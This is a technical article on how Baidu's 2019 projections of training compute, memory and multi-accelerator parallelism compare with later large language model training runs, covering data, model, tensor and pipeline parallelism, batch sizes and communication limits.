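Caches also grew, to 50 megabytes on the H100. Designers therefore added what Baidu had asked for, but they also shifted the balance further toward arithmetic, as Baidu had expected. The original word model, at 272 gigabytes, would just fit on one Blackwell Ultra. At the same subbatch and with 16-bit numbers, each step would need about 0.7 seconds of arithmetic and 3.7 seconds of memory traffic. An epoch would take nearly three years instead of 84, and the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

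Lower precision sped up training more than it reduced memory use. A common way to train transformers stores each parameter and its gradient in 16 bits, but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two 32-bit running averages. This takes 16 bytes per parameter, more than the LSTM's 12.

Much of the demand for memory now comes from running finished models. A transformer that writes text produces one word at a time and rereads its parameters for each one, much as an LSTM does in training. Gains in running models can be far larger than raw arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) indicates, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The high-bandwidth memory used in these accelerators is also scarce. By the end of 2025, SK Hynix and Micron, two of its three main makers, had sold their output for 2026.

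### Total computing, then and now

All five tasks run at 80% of 15.67 TFLOP/s, so multiplying the roofline times by that rate gives the total arithmetic. One epoch takes about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the word model and about 3.8 × 10^24 for the character model. Counting six FLOPs per parameter for each word or character gives lower totals, 1.1 × 10^22 and 3.0 × 10^24. The same rule gives about 3.2 × 10^23 for GPT-3.

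The table compares Baidu's projections with later training runs. The figures for the other GPT models come from Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, and the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from the research institute Epoch AI.

| Training run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Image classification, projected | 9 × 10^19 |
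| Speech recognition, projected | 1 × 10^20 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10^21 |
| Translation, projected | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Word language model, projected | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Character language model, projected | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 |

OpenAI used more computing power than Baidu had projected for the word model within about a year of the paper, and more than it had projected for the character model within about four. Baidu's character projection was equivalent to 9,600 years of work on a single accelerator, and GPT-6 Astra used roughly 250 times that much computing power. Such large runs are not rare, as Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* counts 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. However, Baidu's figures cover only one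 epoch, and recurrent networks often needed several.

### Would anyone pay for it?

A year after the Baidu paper, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that growth of this kind would soon become unaffordable. They used 1,058 research papers in five fields to examine how the accuracy of published systems related to the computing they used. On ImageNet, computing grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, compared with a theoretical best case of the fourth power. They noted that most of the recent growth in computing had come from running more chips for longer, so costs rose about as fast as computing did.

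Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take about 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to do this, and wrote that performance would stagnate without far more efficient methods.

Hestness and colleagues had set the same 5% target and arrived at 9 × 10^19 FLOP per epoch, about a hundred million times less than Thompson and colleagues. Repeated epochs account for only a small part of the gap. Baidu's projection assumes 81 times as many labeled pictures, while the systems that Thompson and colleagues compared were largely trained on the same 1.2 million, and extra computing helps less when the dataset doesn't grow. The Thompson extrapolation was also fragile, because a second curve fitted the data about equally well and gave a cost of 10^19 dollars.

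Spending has since gone well past the point where Thompson and colleagues expected it to stop. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, cost $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Parekh (2026), citing The Information in the newsletter *AI*, puts the data center leases Anthropic has signed at some $530 billion. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. This money also pays for serving customers and for many training runs, so it is not the price of one model. But companies now commit more than the $100 billion that Thompson and colleagues treated as out of the question, because the resulting models bring in revenue. Their analysis counted only benchmark accuracy as a return.

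Their call for efficiency has held up better. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). That is at most a fifth of Grok 4's total, and some of these models advanced the state of the art. A reply to the post points out that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more.

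## Spreading the training over many accelerators

Even with a more efficient output layer, the word model would take 4,671 days per epoch on one accelerator. Hestness and colleagues set a target of 7 days, which requires a 667-fold speedup and so at least 667 accelerators. They used their performance model to look for a workable arrangement. They combined data parallelism, which gives each accelerator a copy of the model and a different part of each batch of examples, with model parallelism, which divides one model's parameters among several accelerators.

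### The plan for 2,048 accelerators

Under data parallelism, each accelerator processes its own 128 examples and computes a gradient, the list of parameter adjustments that would reduce the error on those examples. All copies of the model must stay identical, so the accelerators add up their gradients before updating any parameters. The plan used a ring all-reduce, in which each accelerator passes pieces of its gradient to a neighbor. The neighbor adds its own numbers and passes the sums on, until every accelerator has the total. Each accelerator sends about twice as much data as the gradient contains, however many accelerators there are.

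With 1,024 copies of the model, an epoch takes 6.2 days, compared with 4.6 if the work divided perfectly. The published times imply that exchanging gradients lengthens a step from about 17 seconds to about 23, and utilization falls from 46% to 34%. Each copy also needs about 126 GB of memory, which is more than the 32 GB on the assumed accelerator.

The plan also needs model parallelism because of the memory shortage. The network has four layers, so Hestness and colleagues gave each layer its own accelerator. With 512 copies of the network, this would raise the number of accelerators from 512 to 2,048 and cut the training time from 11.1 days to 7.2. Training would be only 1.5 times faster on four times the hardware, and utilization would drop to 14.5%. The paper doesn't break down this loss, but each layer needs the output of the one before it, so some accelerators presumably wait while others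 work.

The layers also differ in size. The embedding table, which holds the word vectors, takes up 59.5 GB alone. Splitting it into three parts and moving the two smaller ones to the accelerators that hold the recurrent layers evens out the load and adds almost no training time.

| Stage | Accelerators | Batch size | Memory per accelerator | Days per epoch | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
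| One accelerator | 1 | 128 | 114 GB | 4,671 | 46% |
| 1,024 copies | 1,024 | 131,072 | 126 GB | 6.2 | 34% |
| 512 copies | 512 | 65,536 | 126 GB | 11.1 | 38% |
| 512 copies, one layer per accelerator | 2,048 | 65,536 | 60, 17, 17 and 32 GB | 7.2 | 14.5% |
| The same, with the embedding table divided | 2,048 | 65,536 | 32, 31, 31 and 32 GB | 7.2 | 14.5% |

The final plan uses about 14,700 accelerator-days per epoch, roughly three times as many as the single accelerator. It also fills the memory completely.

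Nobody carried out this run. The times come from an optimistic performance model, cover a single epoch, and leave out breakdowns. The riskiest assumption is that a batch of 65,536 examples doesn't increase the number of epochs needed. With that batch, an epoch has about 46,000 parameter updates, compared with some 24 million on one accelerator. Averaging over more examples makes each update more accurate, so training needs fewer updates, but only up to the critical batch size. Beyond it, extra examples add little, and extra epochs use up the time saved on each one.

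Hestness and colleagues cited earlier work that used batches of up to 32,000 examples for images and characters, and thought that 32,000 to 128,000 "may be feasible with future techniques." By their step counts, 65,536 examples contain about 1.7 million words. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues put the critical batch size of their largest transformers at 1 to 2 million tokens, so the plan was at or slightly past the limit of what would have worked.

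### One update per distinct word

A few months earlier, Patwary and other members of the lab had trained real language models on up to 192 GPUs. Their obstacle was also the embedding table. A ring all-reduce adds up gradients row by row, so each row must refer to the same parameters on every GPU. The rows of word-vector gradients don't, because each GPU has read different words. Existing software therefore had every GPU collect every other GPU's full list of updates, with one vector for each word read, including repeats. Memory use and traffic grew in proportion to the number of GPUs.

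Suppose one GPU reads "the cat and the dog" and another reads "the dog and the man." Under the old method, each GPU ends up storing ten update vectors. The new method works like this:

1. Each GPU adds together its own updates for repeated words, which leaves four vectors on each.
2. The GPUs exchange the index numbers of their words. These take up very little space, since a vector has hundreds of entries.
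3. Both GPUs draw up the same list of five distinct words (the, cat, and, dog, man), with zeros for any word they have not read.
4. A ring all-reduce adds the two five-row tables.

The result is the same, with five vectors instead of ten. The saving grows with scale because common words keep recurring. In four large collections of text, the number of distinct words grew as roughly the 0.64 power of the total number of words, so doubling the text in a step raises the number of distinct words by only about 56%.

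Patwary and colleagues calculated that on 256 GPUs this would cut the memory for updates from 35.2 GB to 0.137 GB, a factor of 256. That overestimates the saving, because the calculation treats the number of distinct words as equal to the total number of words raised to the power 0.64, when it is only proportional to that power. For a step on 16 GPUs, the formula gives 28 total words per distinct word, but the measured ratio was 3.4. The saving on 256 GPUs would be about 30-fold after correcting for that measurement.

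To save arithmetic in the output layer, each GPU scored only a random sample of the vocabulary, but independent samples rarely overlap. Giving every GPU the same sample restored the overlap but hurt accuracy. The researchers found that they could keep the accuracy if the number of different samples was at least the number of GPUs raised to the power of 0.64 (about 14 samples for 64 GPUs). They also sent the updates as 16-bit numbers, which halved the traffic.

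The next table shows the results for a word model on the Billion Word dataset, using GPUs with 12 GB of memory.

| GPUs | Hours per epoch, old software | Hours per epoch, new software | Peak memory per GPU, old | Peak memory per GPU, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.1 | 14.6 | 3.9 GB | 1.19 GB |
| 16 | 41.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 GB | not given |
| 24 | 40.4 | 6.4 | 10.3 GB | 1.20 GB |
| 32 | out of memory | 5.4 | – | not given |
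| 64 | out of memory | 4.5 | – | 1.21 GB |

With the old software, adding GPUs made training slower. On 24 GPUs, the new method trained 6.3 times faster and cut memory use from 10.3 to 1.2 GB.

The paper's summary also reports a 6.3-fold speedup for word models from using eight times as many GPUs, but that figure includes the gain from new software. It compares 64 GPUs running the new software with 8 running the old, on a collection of books. When both runs used the new software, the speedup was 2.4-fold on the books and 3.2-fold on the Billion Word text. Character models, which do far more arithmetic per step, sped up 6.6- to 6.7-fold on the same basis.

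On the Billion Word text, models trained with the larger batches were slightly more accurate after five epochs. On the books, the 64-GPU model's perplexity was still about 6% higher than the 16-GPU model's after three epochs. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better.

For the largest run, the team trained a character model on 93 GB of Chinese text from Tieba, Baidu's internet forum. This run used 32 times the data and GPUs of a run on 3 GB and 6 GPUs, and an epoch took 34 hours instead of 27. Perplexity fell from 17.06 to 11.1, which the paper reports as a 35% improvement. In cross-entropy, the unit of Baidu's learning curves, the improvement is 15%. The GPUs ran at about 65% of their peak rate, compared with 14.5% in the 2,048-accelerator plan, but this model fitted on a single GPU.

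### Larger models need fewer steps

Data parallelism shortens an epoch by taking fewer, larger steps, and the critical batch size limits how far that can go. Ardalani and colleagues had found another way to reduce the number of steps in early 2018. They split training time into two factors:

total time = number of steps × time per step

Most people assumed that larger models take longer to train, because each step involves more arithmetic. The Baidu team found that the number of steps falls as the model grows. They fitted the relation

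steps ≈ a·D^k₁ / M^k₂ + b

where D is the amount of data, M is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants for each task. They counted the steps a model needed to come within 1% of its lowest error on held-out examples. They widened the layers and kept the batch size and learning rate fixed. The pattern appeared in word models, character models and speech recognition.

If time per step grows in proportion to M, total time changes as M^(1−k₂), so a larger model finishes sooner only if k₂ is above 1 or if the hardware keeps time per step from growing as fast as M. In one test, with character models on an existing NVIDIA GPU, total time fell as the models grew. Because of the constant b, growth beyond a certain size no longer reduces the number of steps.

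The tests were small. The character models trained on 0.01% to 0.4% of the Billion Word dataset, or about 400,000 to 17 million characters. The word models used at most a tenth of the dataset, and the speech models at most 2,000 hours of audio. Many of the models were also larger than their data required, since extra parameters barely changed the lowest error.

Ardalani and colleagues concluded that hardware designers should treat model parallelism as a basic requirement. Training steps must run one after another, but several accelerators can share the arithmetic within each step. A larger model has fewer steps to run and more work to divide within each one. The team asked for faster links between accelerators. Their plan a year later illustrated the need, since dividing the model among accelerators cut utilization by more than half.

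The same three researchers followed this up in a longer manuscript, *Empirically Characterizing Overparameterization Impact on Convergence*. They found that the parameters of a wider network end up closer to their starting values, and that training reaches their final values in larger steps that point in more similar directions.

Transformers behave similarly. AIhub's *Speeding up transformer training and inference by increasing model size* (2020) describes language modeling and translation experiments in which larger models reached a given error in fewer updates and less time. It recommends training a large model and stopping early, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues advised the same year.

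### Dividing the model after 2019

Mostofa Patwary, the first author of the paper on the Baidu experiment, moved to NVIDIA and worked on a better way to divide a model. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) split each layer of a transformer across several GPUs, which work on it at the same time.

Much of a transformer layer consists of pairs of matrix products. Each GPU holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can compute its share of both products without communicating with the other GPUs. The GPUs then exchange and add up their partial results. A layer needs two such exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues also split the embedding table by vocabulary.

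NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* describes training a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100 GPUs, with each of 64 copies of the model split across 8 GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76% of the speed it reached when training a smaller model alone, or about 23% of its peak rate. Splitting the model depended on fast links, which carried 300 GB per second between GPUs in the same server and 100 GB per second between servers.

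Developers now combine several techniques, three of which address the problems in Baidu's plan:

- **Tensor parallelism** is the Megatron method of dividing individual matrices.
- **Pipeline parallelism** places different layers on different accelerators, as Baidu did, and feeds each batch through in small portions so that all the layers can work at the same time.
- **Sharded optimizer states** spread the running averages used in updating the parameters across the copies of the model, so that each accelerator stores only a part of them.

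Recent training runs have used similar or larger numbers of accelerators. The models from 2024 onward in the table below, except Baidu's, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Accelerators | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's word model (2019, planned) | 2,048, similar to the V100 | 14.5% |
| Megatron-LM (2019) | 512 V100 | about 23% |
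| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 39–44% |
| A.X K1 (2026) | 1,024, later 1,536 H200 | about 39%, assumed in planning |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 18–21% |

Baidu's figure is a share of the peak rate for 32-bit arithmetic, and the others are shares of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the same number of accelerators as Baidu's plan. It processed 273 billion tokens a day, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). At that rate, it would have processed Baidu's projected 77 billion words (about 108 billion tokens, at 1.4 tokens per word) in about nine and a half hours. It used a pipeline instead of tensor parallelism because export rules had left its GPUs with slower links. The GPUs were still idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second step while the pipeline filled and emptied.

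Reflection's Beam model uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, almost exactly the size of Baidu's projected word model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also covers breakdowns, which Baidu's plan left out. The run stopped and recovered 103 times in 21.9 days, and a typical restart took about an hour to bring the GPUs back near full speed. Only 77% of the time went into steps that counted toward the final model. At the average utilization of 18%, those steps amounted to about 14% of the computation the GPUs could have done over the whole run.

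### Communication and batch size as limits

Baidu assumed links of 56 GB per second between accelerators. Links between racks or servers are still about that fast. Reflection's and DeepSeek's both carried 50 GB per second per GPU, though about 40 GB per second was usable on DeepSeek's. Peak arithmetic rates have meanwhile risen from 15.67 TFLOP/s at 32 bits to about 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Links within a rack now carry 900 GB per second, so developers keep the heaviest traffic there.

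Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, analyze when communication holds training back. In many current systems, each GPU stores only a fraction of the parameters and fetches the rest shortly before using them. This saves memory, but it moves 1.5 times as much data as ordinary data parallelism, or more if a step processes its batch in several portions. The fetching costs no time if the GPU can do other arithmetic meanwhile. For a large group of GPUs, the ratio between the two is roughly

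arithmetic time ÷ fetching time ≈ 2sB / (wF)

where s is the number of tokens each GPU processes at once, B is the bandwidth, w is the number of bytes per parameter, and F is the arithmetic rate the GPU achieves. The size of the parameter matrix cancels out, because a larger matrix takes proportionally longer both to fetch and to use. At 1,000 TFLOP/s and 2 bytes per parameter, a GPU needs about 1,100 tokens to hide the fetching over links of 900 GB per second, and about 10,000 over links of 100.

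The effect of communication therefore depends on batch size. If the batch stays the same, doubling the number of GPUs halves the tokens on each, leaving less arithmetic to overlap with communication. Fan and colleagues measured this effect on a model with 2 trillion parameters. When they went from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs and increased the batch as well, each GPU kept 98% of its speed. When they doubled the GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 with a fixed batch, each kept 92%. The batch on 12,288 GPUs was about 100 million tokens, far more than the 1.7 million words in Baidu's plan.

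Batches of that order are now common, and hardware partly determines their size. When the South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, the recommended batch size under the rule it used was about 54 million tokens, but it chose 64 million because larger batches made better use of the GPUs (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). It raised this to about 75 million when it expanded from 1,024 GPUs to 1,536. The company started with batches an eighth of the full size and increased them gradually to keep early training stable.
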